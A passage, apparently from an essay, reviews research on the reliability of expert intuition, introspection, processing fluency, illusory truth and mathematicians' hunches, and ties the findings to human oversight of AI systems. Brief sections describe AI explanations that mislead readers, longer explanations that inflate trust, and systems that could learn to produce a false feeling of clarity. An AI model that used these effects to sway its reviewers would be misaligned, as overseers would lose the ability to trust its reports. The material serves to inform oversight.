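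The researchers also added up the judgments of four birds. Individually, the birds rated a cancerous slide above a harmless one between 73 and 85 percent of the time, while their combined score did so 99 percent of the time. But all four had already trained on every slide, so this result measures the group's memory rather than its ability to judge new cases.

### Spotting text written by AI

Telling AI-written text from human writing is a newer perceptual skill, and it has developed without any training course. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine freelancers to read magazine and newspaper articles and say which ones an AI system had written. Each set contained 30 articles by people and 30 by AI with the same headlines.

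Four of the freelancers rarely or never used AI for writing. They caught 57 percent of the AI articles but also wrongly accused about half of the human authors of using AI, so they were more or less guessing. The other five used AI for writing all the time, for example to edit its drafts. They caught 93 percent and wrongly accused about 4 percent of the human authors. Yet the two groups were almost equally confident, averaging 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5.

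Five people is a small sample, but the way the researchers recruited them makes the result more convincing. After one frequent AI user did almost perfectly in a first trial, they recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, and all four did well. None of them received feedback during the study, but they had probably received plenty at work, because people who ask an AI system for a draft know that the AI wrote it.

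Unlike the radiologists, these readers could name many of their cues, including words that AI overuses, such as "vibrant", "crucial" and "testament", formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that human reporters keep writing "says" where AI tends to use "notes" or "explains". The inexperienced readers wrongly believed that any fancy word or neutral tone was a sign of AI, and that people make fewer grammatical mistakes than AI does.

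To test whether the cues were enough, Russell and colleagues compiled them into a guidebook and instructed an AI model, GPT-4o, to use it to judge the articles. It caught all of the ordinary GPT-4o articles, but only 3 percent of those that a newer model, OpenAI's o1-Pro, had written with instructions to sound human. The five experienced readers, voting together, caught all of these o1-Pro articles. Either the readers were using something they had not written down, or GPT-4o could not apply the cues they had written down. Giving the guidebook to inexperienced people would have helped show which.

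The researchers made the task harder in stages, first switching to a different company's model, then paraphrasing the articles, and finally using o1-Pro, which came out during the study. The table shows the percentage of AI articles that each experienced reader caught.

| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, told to sound human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 90 |
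| 2 | 97 | 80 | 87 | 90 | 87 |
| 3 | 87 | 100 | 93 | 17 | 0 |
| 4 | 90 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| Majority vote | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 |

The readers' majority vote was wrong about only one of the study's 300 articles, an AI text taken for human writing, but accuracy varied between readers. Reader 2 relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary and had never used Claude, whose common words are different. In the Claude part of the study, this reader missed a fifth of the AI texts and labelled 30 percent of the human-written ones as AI. Three other readers who had never used Claude each caught at least 97 percent of its articles, so some cues carry over from one model to another.

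Reader 3 had been among the best until o1-Pro was introduced. This reader treated informal writing as a sign of a human author, but o1-Pro could also write informally. In the last set, Reader 3 judged 59 of the 60 articles to be human-written. The readers never learned which answers were right, so Reader 3 could not have discovered the problem from the task.

The average reader caught 93 percent of the AI articles in the first set and 74 percent in the last. Several generations of models have appeared since o1-Pro was released in December 2024, so the readers' success at spotting its articles is weak evidence that they could spot the writing of current models.

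## What happens when experts explain themselves or think for longer

Radiologists who sense that a scan is abnormal can't say what they are responding to, while people who are good at spotting AI-written text can list many of their cues. When people who have to act on such judgments ask experts to explain them or to take more time, either request may change the judgment, and the explanation may be inaccurate.

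### Plausible reasons

In an experiment published in 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution to find was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier set a cord swinging as he wandered around the room, and they typically thought of the pendulum within 45 seconds.

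Maier then asked where the idea had come from. People said things like "It just dawned on me", and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. Some people had first seen a weight twirling on a cord, a hint Maier had found useless. All of them credited that hint and denied that the real one had helped.

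Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, used this experiment and many others to argue that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgments. In their view, people asked for a reason look for a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, but feel as if they are looking inward.

Nisbett and Bellows tested the idea. Women read a long job application in which the researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades or had spilled coffee at the interview. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how such facts would affect someone's ratings. The researchers measured each fact's real effect by comparing the ratings of women who had read it with those of women who had not. The table shows correlations.

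| Quality rated | Women's explanations and the real effects | Women's explanations and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Everyone knows that good grades suggest intelligence, so the women could be right about that without insight into their own thinking. They were mostly wrong about the other three qualities, in much the same way as the outsiders.

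But each correlation rests on only five facts, so the figures are rough. When Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller reanalysed the data in 1978, they found evidence that the women did know something about their own reasoning. Newell and Shanks say that in later studies, people's own explanations predicted their responses better than observers did.

Newell and Shanks also dispute the best-known of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, in which passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it mattered. Newell and Shanks suggest that people looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the last. If so, they were truthful in saying they had judged by quality, and position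 mattered only because it determined which pair they saw last. Even so, anyone who relied on their explanation would have wrongly believed that one pair was better.

Nisbett and Wilson admit they looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. Their participants were also not experts in what they judged. But Newell and Shanks describe a 1972 study of 13 stockbrokers, in which the weights the brokers said they gave to eight factors correlated only 0.34 with the weights researchers inferred from their decisions.

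Some of that gap may come from the method. Researchers often invent cases in which the cues are unrelated so that they can separate the effect of each cue. But a doctor who knows that overweight patients often have high blood pressure may use either fact as a stand-in for the other. The doctor would truthfully call both important, while the analysis would show only moderate reliance on each.

### Explaining a choice one never made

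It is usually hard to prove that a particular person's explanation is false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to do it with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They asked 120 people to choose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over a photograph and asked people to explain why they had chosen it. It was usually the one they had chosen, but three times the experimenter secretly handed over the other one.

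People immediately noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13 percent). Even when the faces looked quite different and people had unlimited time to choose, they noticed no more than 27 percent of the time. Including people who said afterwards that they had noticed something brings the overall figure to at most 26 percent. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

People readily explained choices they had not made. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some explanations mentioned features that only the face they had not chosen had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they liked her dark hair. Others still fitted the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the photograph they were shown looked solemn. Johansson told the British Psychological Society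 that, according to later interviews, people had not simply been afraid to say something was odd.

The effect also occurs with tastes and smells, not only with choices between strangers' faces, which don't matter much to most people and which they may barely have remembered. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports that people noticed no more than a third of swaps between jams or teas they had just tasted or smelled. Even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they noticed no more than half.

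Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people usually invent their explanations, but their experiment does not establish this. In the swapped trials, people had to explain a choice they hadn't made, and they may often be right about their reasons when nobody has deceived them. The experiment does show that a listener can't tell an invented reason from a real one by how detailed or confident it sounds.

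### Thinking aloud

K. Anders Ericsson, a psychologist who studied expertise, and Herbert Simon replied that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for the wrong information. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), they argue that people can accurately report only what they were paying attention to. People who are asked why they did something must guess if they never paid attention to the cause, because they have no memory of it.

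Ericsson and Simon therefore prefer to have people think aloud while they work, as de Groot's chess players did. They distinguish three levels of report:

- At the first level, people say words that are already in their minds, such as the digits in a sum.
- At the second, they put something else into words, such as an image of a chess position.
- At the third, they must select or work out what to say, for example when they explain their motives or describe hand movements they would normally ignore.

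Ericsson and Simon argue that the first two levels don't alter how people think, while the third can, because it directs attention to things they would otherwise have ignored.

Explanations given afterwards are less reliable because people forget, and because interviewers tend to ask general questions such as "How did you do these tasks?" Specific answers are better evidence than general ones. Someone who says only that they broke a problem into parts may be guessing, but someone who names the parts, and whose account matches the steps they took, probably remembers doing it. The interviews that identified neonatal nurses' cues were retrospective, but they asked about particular cases.

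Newell and Shanks describe an experiment that supports asking people about their judgments soon after they make them. People learned to make predictions from several cues, and after each prediction they rated how much they had relied on each cue. Their ratings agreed well with the weights researchers inferred from the predictions, and giving ratings did not change how accurately they predicted.

Chess players' reports of their own thinking can also be only partly accurate. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* examines positions where a familiar idea distracts players from a better move. Most players said afterwards that they had considered the familiar move first, which matched their eye movements. But in an earlier experiment, experts said they were looking for alternatives while their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the familiar solution.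 Players seem to have remembered a move they had thought of without knowing what was guiding their search.

Ericsson and Simon note that practice makes thinking more automatic and leaves fewer intermediate steps to report. This limits what thinking aloud can reveal about intuition. A radiologist who glances at a scan and feels that it is abnormal may have little to say except "it looks bad".

### Describing a face

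Putting a judgment into words could also make it worse. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported an effect they called verbal overshadowing. In their study, people who watched a video of a bank robbery and then described the robber's face were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than people who did an unrelated task instead.

In 2014, dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment, following plans they had registered in advance. When people described the robber immediately after the video, they were 4 percentage points less likely to identify him. When they described him 20 minutes later, shortly before seeing the line-up, they were 16 points less likely to do so. The effect is therefore real, but it depends heavily on timing and was smaller than in the original report.

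Every line-up in these experiments included the robber, so the results can't show whether describing a face makes people worse at telling faces apart or just less willing to pick anyone. The experiments also didn't test experts who describe things for a living. Still, recording a judgment before asking for the reasons is an easy way to guard against the effect.

### What more time adds in chess

Chess offers a good way to compare first ideas with considered ones, because a computer can score both. In 2012, Jerad Moxley and colleagues gave players five minutes to find the best move in each of several positions while thinking aloud. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, report that the stronger players had an average rating of 2194 and the weaker ones 1836. Grandmasters are usually above 2500. In both groups, the final move was better on average than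 the first one mentioned, especially in hard positions. The players' willingness to change their minds also depended on the difficulty:

| Players | Kept their first move, easy positions | Kept their first move, hard positions |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 73% | 22% |
| Weaker | 50% | 25% |

The stronger players usually stayed with their first idea on easy positions. But on hard ones they abandoned it about as often as the weaker players did, and thinking further usually helped them.

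Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) object in *Intuition in chess* that the first move a player mentions may not be very intuitive. In similar experiments, players spent two or three minutes getting to know a position before proposing a move. If Moxley's players did the same, their "first" moves already involved some deliberation, and the experiment may understate how much thinking helps.

To measure quicker judgments, Chassy and colleagues showed 56 positions for five seconds each to 63 players, 17 of them world-class. The players used a seven-point scale to rate who was ahead. Differences in playing strength accounted for 44 percent of the variation in their errors, so strong players see a great deal in five seconds. However, all groups tended to be less accurate when the board had more pieces.

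Even grandmasters play worse when they have to hurry. Vidulich and Tsang compared how 20 of them played in tournaments that allowed about three minutes a move and in blitz tournaments, which allowed about 7.5 seconds. They used a chess program to measure how much worse each move was than the best available move. The average loss per move rose from 0.20 of a pawn in the slower games to 0.38 in blitz, and 18 of the 20 players did worse in blitz.

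Simon and Fernand Gobet tested Simon's claim that masters play only slightly worse against many opponents at once by looking at the results of Garry Kasparov, then world champion. Kasparov performed at a rating of 2646 against several strong players at once, compared with 2750 in ordinary games. Gobet and Simon thought this a small drop, but critics pointed out that it would have moved him from first to about 60th in the world.

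Both sides have a point because they are asking different questions. Vidulich and Tsang cite an earlier analysis in which players' ranking in blitz explained 64 to 81 percent of the variation in their ranking by ordinary ratings. Most of the difference between better and worse players therefore already shows in fast play. But each player would still play better with more time, and an overseer deciding whether to rely on one important result can usually take more than 7.5 seconds.

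It is less clear whether the benefit of extra time shrinks with expertise. According to Raab and colleagues, who repeated the experiment, *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) tested 34 players and found that more time improved the moves of most players but not those of the strongest group. That group had only about ten members and saw only four positions, so the study could easily have missed an improvement. Outside chess, *When should I trust my gut?* (2012) reports that people who knew more about basketball or designer handbags gained more from judging by intuition instead of analysis. The researchers chose tasks that are hard to break into parts, such as telling real handbags from fakes. Careful thought may help less with these tasks than in chess, where a player can calculate what follows from a move.

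Strong players are also better at deciding when to think. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 12 million online games. For each position, it compared the move a chess program chose after a very shallow search with the one it chose after a deep search. If the deep search found a much better move, thinking was worthwhile. Players spent longer on such positions, and this tendency was greater among stronger players. They seem to recognise the kind of position in which a quick answer is risky, though it doesn't follow that they can tell when a particular intuition is wrong.

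### Steps that surgeons leave out

Experts' explanations can also be true but incomplete. In a 2014 study, Maura Sullivan and colleagues recorded three surgeons teaching an emergency operation that opens a patient's airway through the neck. The researchers compared the lessons with a full list of steps compiled from detailed interviews with surgeons. On average, the teachers left out 51 percent of the actions and 73 percent of the decisions.

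When the researchers interviewed the same three surgeons, careful prompting raised the share of steps they described from 44 percent to 66 percent, so the surgeons knew much of what they had left out. They may have omitted some steps because they expected trainees to know them already, and three surgeons are a small sample.

Asking experts for their reasons provides real information, but requiring reasons encourages people to invent them. If a reviewer's doubts about an AI system's work count only when they come with an explanation, the reviewer will learn to supply one, whether or not it is what prompted the doubt. It would be better to let a doubt count without an explanation if the reviewer's past doubts have usually been right, and to ask about the particular case afterwards.

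Nisbett and Wilson proposed testing whether an explanation reflects self-knowledge by comparing its accuracy with that of a guess by an outsider who knows only the general situation. An explanation that is no more accurate than the guess can still be useful. For example, a reviewer may be wrong about what prompted a doubt but still point to a real flaw in the work that other people can check.

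## Experiments on the feeling of being right

Experts who can't explain a judgment accurately can still say how sure of it they feel. Kahneman and Klein gave this feeling little weight because professionals without skill have it too. Other psychologists have studied what produces it, often by making people surer of something without giving them better evidence.

One source of the feeling of being right is processing fluency, the ease with which a person perceives, reads or understands something. In *Metacognitive experiences as information*, Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021) list influences on fluency such as text contrast, legible handwriting, clear recordings and familiar accents. Repetition, rhyme and symmetry also make things easier to process. In *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, Rolf Reber (not Arthur Reber, who devised the artificial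 grammars) and Unkelbach (2010) argue that people notice the overall ease but can't tell where it came from. A clearly printed sentence may therefore feel much like one that is easy because it fits what the reader knows.

### Easy to read, easy to believe

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether people are more likely to believe statements that are easier to read. They showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", some about famous cities and some about obscure ones. Each appeared on a white screen, either in a highly visible colour such as blue or red or in a fainter one such as yellow or light blue. The students judged the fainter statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the more visible ones somewhat more often. The colour of a statement has no bearing on whether it is true, so the ease of reading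 seems to have influenced their judgments.

The legibility of a statement did not much affect whether people judged it true. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, put the effect at 0.13 standard deviations. They cite a later study of hard-to-read lettering with an effect of 0.12, and another, on colour contrast, with an effect of 0.51. In the experiment with the largest effect, easy statements followed a run of harder ones, and ease seems to matter more when it is surprising. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, there is still little research on legibility and truth compared with the large literature on repetition.

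A similar bias appears in arithmetic. *The use of heuristics in intuitive mathematical judgment* (Reber, Brun and Mitterndorfer, 2008) reports two experiments in which people saw additions with patterns of dots in place of numbers and had to decide very quickly whether each sum was correct. They accepted more sums when the patterns were symmetrical, whether the sums were right or wrong. Symmetry therefore made people more willing to say yes, and didn't merely make the dots easier to count, which would have led them to reject more of the incorrect sums.

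Reber and colleagues connect this with anecdotes about mathematicians who take beauty as a sign of truth. The comparison is loose, because the participants made snap decisions about small sums, whereas mathematicians can check their work.

### Repetition and prior knowledge

The best-studied way to make a claim easier to process is to repeat it. In a 1977 experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, people heard 40 statements, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and rated how likely each was to be true. In a later session they rated 20 of the same statements mixed with 20 new ones and gave the repeated statements higher ratings. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, although repetition raises belief in true statements as well as false ones.

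People are more likely to judge a statement true if they have heard it before. They may remember hearing it and take that as evidence for it, but the effect also occurs with statements they don't recognise, which is the main reason for thinking that ease of processing plays a part. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, a 2026 study that modelled people's response times, found that they read repeated questions faster and were more inclined to answer "true".

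*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. People judged repeated statements truer than new ones by an average of 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for small studies, which tended to report larger effects. The effect was only 0.17 for news headlines, perhaps because readers are more wary of them. General warnings that some statements might be false made no clear difference to the effect, nor did the time people had to answer.

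What people did when they first met a statement mattered much more:

| First encounter | Later effect of repetition |
|---|---|
| Just read or heard it | 0.47 |
| Did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting it was | 0.42 |
| Judged whether it was true | 0.10 |
| Received a sign that it was false | −0.18 |

The 0.10 is small enough that it could be zero, and the negative figure means that people believed repeated statements less than new ones. In a well-known 1992 experiment, people learned that everything one voice told them was false, yet later still found its statements truer than new ones. The meta-analysis suggests this result is unusual. However, the studies compared in the table also differed in other ways, and Ye and colleagues note that the benefit of initially judging truth seems to wear off after about two days. An overseer who reads an AI system's report to assess it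 may be better protected against the effect of repetition than a colleague who skims it for something else, at least for the rest of that day.

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made statements seem truer even when people knew the answer. Half of the statements concerned things the participants knew, and repetition affected those too. They concluded that people often judge a statement by how easy it is to process, without consulting what they know.

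*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this conclusion with a comparison of two models. Let F be the chance that a reader goes by ease and answers "true", K the chance that the reader retrieves the relevant fact, and G the chance of guessing "true" when neither happens. If ease comes first, the chance of calling a false statement true is

F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G.

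If knowledge comes first, it is

(1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G].

Suppose a reader almost certainly knows the statement is false (K = 0.9) and guesses evenly (G = 0.5), and that repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.2. The chance of believing the statement then rises from 14.5 to 24 percent in the ease-first model, but only from 5.5 to 6 percent in the knowledge-first model. The models therefore disagree most about statements that people confidently know to be false, and few earlier experiments had included any.

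When the researchers refitted both models to seven older data sets, neither was clearly better. They then ran a new experiment in which 198 people judged statements that included absurd falsehoods. Repetition raised belief in the absurd falsehoods by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.37 for true statements. The knowledge-first model fitted these results far better than the other model. In a second experiment, 126 students saw a helpful or an irrelevant hint before each statement. The helpful hints made them much more accurate but did not shrink the effect of repetition.

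Knowledge thus seems to weaken the effect without eliminating it. *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect* also found that repetition increased belief when people had the relevant knowledge available, even after a cue meant to motivate them to use it.

Repetition can also affect how credible people find a speaker and what they think they already knew. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) found in four preregistered experiments that people came to see the source of repeated statements as more credible. The Debrief's *Repetition Creates False Memories* describes a study in which people came to believe they had known repeated information all along. A reviewer halfway through a long report could mistake a claim from its opening pages for background knowledge and then use it to check the rest.

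### Deciding whether to think again

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? Most people immediately think of "10 cents", and most of them give that answer. The correct answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

People sometimes don't check a sum even when it is easy to check. Ackerman and Thompson (2017) describe a "feeling of rightness", the degree to which the first solution that comes to mind feels right. They distinguish it from final confidence, which is a person's estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct after any further thought. The feeling of rightness comes earlier and affects whether the person thinks any further.

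In 2011, Valerie Thompson and colleagues had people answer each reasoning problem twice. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind and rated how right it felt, then took as long as they liked to reconsider. When the first answer felt less right, they spent longer on the problem and were more likely to change their answer. First answers that came quickly tended to feel more right.

A quick answer is sometimes a good sign, as when a chess master recognizes a familiar pattern. But a wrong answer can also come quickly because the wording of the question suggests it, and people are then less likely to check it and find the mistake. People who correctly answer "5 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem have often thought of 10 cents first and know that they avoided a trap. Those who stop at 10 cents have no second answer to compare it with, so they have less reason to doubt themselves.

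Hard-to-read fonts do not seem to help people solve problems of this kind. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues reported that 40 students solved more of them when the questions were in such a font, which suggested that difficulty might encourage thinking if ease discourages it. But in 2015 Andrew Meyer and colleagues pooled 17 tests of the effect and found that the font made no difference. Making an AI system's report harder to read is therefore unlikely to help anyone find its errors.

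### Sudden insight

In 2016, Carola Salvi and colleagues tested whether answers that come suddenly and feel certain tend to be correct. They gave people several kinds of puzzle with short time limits. In one kind, people had to find a word that goes with each of three others, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce" (the answer is "apple"). After each answer, people said whether it had come as a sudden insight or they had worked it out step by step.

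In the word puzzles, 94 percent of the insights were correct, compared with 78 percent of the worked-out answers. Insights were also correct more often in the visual puzzles.

Part of the gap probably comes from when people are willing to answer. Someone working step by step usually has a partial solution to guess from as time runs out, whereas someone waiting for an insight has nothing to offer until it comes. These puzzles also have one correct solution, which people can test as soon as they think of it, for example by checking whether "apple" goes with all three words. An insight into why an experiment failed, or whether a long proof is sound, can't be tested that quickly.

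In an experiment published by Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues in 2020, 300 people read factual claims in which one word was scrambled, as in "ithlium is the lightest of all metals". They tried to unscramble the word, then rated how true the claim was. They gave higher ratings to claims whose anagrams they had solved, even when the claims were false. The effect was largest, at about 0.63 standard deviations, when solving the anagram had come with an "aha" feeling. Unscrambling a word is no evidence that the sentence around it is true, so people seem to have mistaken the feeling of solving the anagram for a sign that the claim was true.

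Prior knowledge is another possible explanation, since someone who already knows that lithium is the lightest metal will find the anagram easier and will also rate the claim as true. In 2022 the group repeated the test with statements about human nature and the world that nobody can look up, such as that people's core qualities are fixed. The 3,000 participants again gave higher ratings when they solved the anagram and when they had an "aha" feeling. In a further experiment with 1,564 people, the effect occurred only when the statement and the insight came at the same time. This makes prior knowledge a less likely explanation, although people may still find it easier to unscramble statements they agree with.

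The two groups' results are compatible. A sudden insight can be good evidence about the problem a person has just solved but no evidence about a claim they happen to see at the same time. People don't reliably distinguish the two, so the rest of an argument could seem sounder than it is when readers work out one satisfying step themselves.

### Longer explanations from AI systems

Explanations from AI systems offer a more direct test, because researchers can change the wording and length of an explanation without changing the answer. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a language model's answers to test questions and its explanations, then asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its normal explanations. Longer explanations made them even more confident, but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

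Processing fluency can't fully explain this, since a longer text takes more effort to read. People may instead treat length as a sign of knowledge or care. That is often reasonable with human writers, who seldom write three detailed paragraphs about a subject they know nothing about, but a language model can write that much whether or not it knows the subject.

When the researchers changed the explanations so that their wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The participants were not experts in the subjects of the questions, and the models are now old. But people's judgments improved because the new wording conveyed how likely each answer was to be right, which the fluent prose had obscured.

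Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2025) studied explanations meant to mislead. About 1,200 people judged news headlines with the help of an AI system. When the system was wrong about a headline, it misled people more if it explained its verdict than if it gave only the verdict. Logically invalid explanations were less persuasive, so readers were not responding to smooth writing alone and could notice a bad inference. A false premise in a valid argument would be harder to catch.

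### Whether ease deserves any trust

Philosophers have drawn on this kind of research to question the sense of understanding, the satisfying feeling that an explanation has made something clear. J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that this feeling is poor evidence that an explanation is correct. He traced much of it to overconfidence and hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one could have predicted it. For Trout, a good explanation accurately describes how things work, whether or not anyone finds it satisfying.

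C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) that people use a feeling of clarity as a signal that they have thought about a question enough, since nobody has time to investigate everything. Anyone who can produce that feeling artificially can therefore get people to stop inquiring too early. Conspiracy theories produce it by giving every event the same simple explanation, and official rankings produce it by reducing a complicated institution to a number. Nguyen advises people to be suspicious of ideas that feel unusually satisfying, much as they learn to be wary of food designed to be irresistible.

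In experiments on the feeling of rightness, people tend to stop thinking when an answer feels right, which supports Nguyen's starting point. His argument doesn't require a human manipulator. A system trained on people's approval could learn to produce clarity because people reward it.

Reber and Unkelbach defend ease as a guide. They adopt the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that gives more true answers than false ones, and they argue that most statements people encounter are true. Suppose 90 percent of the statements someone has met before are true, and the person calls 60 percent of them true because they feel easy. The share of correct judgments is then

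0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58,

which is better than chance.

But this calculation assumes that repetition makes true and false statements equally easy to process, in which case ease can't help anyone tell them apart. Because 90 percent of the statements are true, a person who called 60 percent of them true at random would also be right 58 percent of the time, and one who called all of them true would be right 90 percent of the time.

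Another part of their case is stronger. There is only one correct figure for a pyramid's height but any number of wrong ones, so people should meet the correct figure more often than any particular error. True statements also fit together, and experiments have found that people process related words more easily than unrelated ones even when they haven't noticed the relation. Suppose that true statements feel easy 60 percent of the time and false ones 30 percent. Then even if only half of all statements are true, two in three of the easy ones will be. Ease is informative here because the two rates differ. If a writer makes false claims read as smoothly as true ones, ease no longer indicates truth, though it feels the same to the reader.

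In a 2007 study, Christian Unkelbach tested whether feedback could teach people to read the feeling differently. He had people judge simple statements and told them whether each judgment was right. In one condition, all the easily legible statements were false and all the faint ones true. When people in this condition later judged obscure statements without feedback, they believed the faint ones more. The training also carried over to repetition, so that they believed new statements more than repeated ones.

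Silva and colleagues replicated only part of this. In their first experiment, 20 students learned that legible statements were false, and another 25 went through training in which every repeated statement was false. Afterwards the first group called 46 percent of the legible statements true and 51 percent of the faint ones, a small difference in the direction they had learned. The second group still called 62 percent of the repeated statements true, compared with 54 percent of the new ones.

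A second experiment, with data from 47 students, trained them on legibility alone and then varied legibility and repetition together. Students who had learned to distrust legible text still distrusted it. But they called about 74 percent of repeated statements true and 57 percent of new ones, a larger gap than among students whose training had linked legibility with truth. Silva and colleagues suggest that people learn over a lifetime that familiar claims are usually true, and that 60 practice statements can't easily undo this. Longer training might work better, but an overseer who had learned to distrust polished prose could still believe a claim more after reading it several times.

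## The record of intuition in mathematics and physics

Mathematicians often believe a statement for years before anyone proves it, and a proof or a counterexample eventually shows whether they were right. We can therefore check the hunches of great mathematicians against certain answers, which is rarely possible with other experts. Physicists can check theirs in a similar way with experiments, and occasionally with mathematics.

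Many of these hunches differed from those of the neonatal nurses. Euler, for instance, could state every step of his reasoning, including one he could not justify. Like the nurses' hunches, his sense that this step was safe came from long practice.

### Results that came before their proofs

In the 17th century, mathematicians began looking for the exact value of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, the sum of the inverse squares. The Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler found it in the 1730s by treating an infinite expression as if it were an ordinary polynomial. A polynomial that equals 1 at zero is a product of simple factors, one for each of its roots. Euler applied this rule to

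sin x / x = 1 − x²/6 + x⁴/120 − …

which is zero at ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on. He wrote

sin x / x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives an x² coefficient of −(1/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …). This must equal −1/6, so the sum is π²/6, or about 1.644934.

The rule can fail for infinite expressions. For example, multiplying sin x / x by eˣ gives a different function with the same zeros. But Euler had already calculated the sum to several decimal places, and the value from his method matched. The method also gave the right answer for another series whose value mathematicians already knew. He published a sounder proof within a decade, and 19th-century mathematicians worked out when the factoring step is valid.

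Srinivasa Ramanujan, a largely self-taught Indian mathematician, filled notebooks with formulas in the early 20th century, mostly without proofs. The first term of one of his series for 1/π gives π to six decimal places. In 1985 the programmer William Gosper used that series to compute 17 million digits of π, before anyone had proved it correct. Jonathan and Peter Borwein published a proof in 1987. Ramanujan left only hints of how he found such formulas, but he knew a great deal about the functions behind them and did extensive numerical calculations.

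Bruce Berndt and other mathematicians later spent about two decades working through more than 3,000 of Ramanujan's results and found very few serious mistakes. His worst errors concerned prime numbers. He sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy formulas for counting primes that he wrongly thought were almost exact. Hardy concluded that Ramanujan had missed the terms that make the primes irregular because he didn't know the theory of complex functions.

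The British physicist Paul Dirac needed a way to describe something concentrated at a single point. In the late 1920s he introduced a "function" δ(x) that is zero everywhere except at x = 0 and yet has a total area of 1. No ordinary function behaves like this, because the area above a single point is zero however high the function goes. The mathematician John von Neumann objected to it, but Dirac got correct answers. He used δ inside integrals, where it has one simple effect:

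∫ f(x) δ(x) dx = f(0).

In the 1940s the French mathematician Laurent Schwartz turned this effect into a definition. In his theory, δ is a rule that takes a smooth function and returns its value at zero. Dirac's calculations had worked because he used δ only in ways the rule allows. Schwartz's theory gives no general meaning to δ multiplied by itself, so a physicist who relied on intuition there could get nonsense.

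### Counting curves on the quintic

In 1991 physicists used unproved reasoning to get a number that contradicted a calculation by mathematicians. Geometers wanted to know how many curves of each degree lie in the quintic threefold, a three-dimensional space defined by a single equation of degree five. They had known since the 19th century that a typical quintic threefold contains 2,875 straight lines, and in 1986 Sheldon Katz counted 609,250 conics, which are curves of degree two. The next case was cubics, which are curves of degree three.

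The physicists Philip Candelas, Xenia de la Ossa, Paul Green and Linda Parkes came to the problem from string theory. String theorists had noticed that two differently shaped spaces, which they called mirrors, can lead to the same physics. One physical quantity depends on the curve counts and is very hard to calculate on the quintic. On the mirror space, the same quantity comes from a differential equation that the four physicists could solve. They obtained the series

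5 + 2,875q + 4,876,875q² + 8,564,575,000q³ + …

If n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of lines, conics and cubics, then by their rule the coefficient of q is n₁, that of q² is n₁ + 8n₂ and that of q³ is n₁ + 27n₃. The first coefficient gives the known 2,875 lines. The second gives (4,876,875 − 2,875)/8 = 609,250 conics, which is also right. The third gives

(8,564,575,000 − 2,875)/27 = 317,206,375 cubics.

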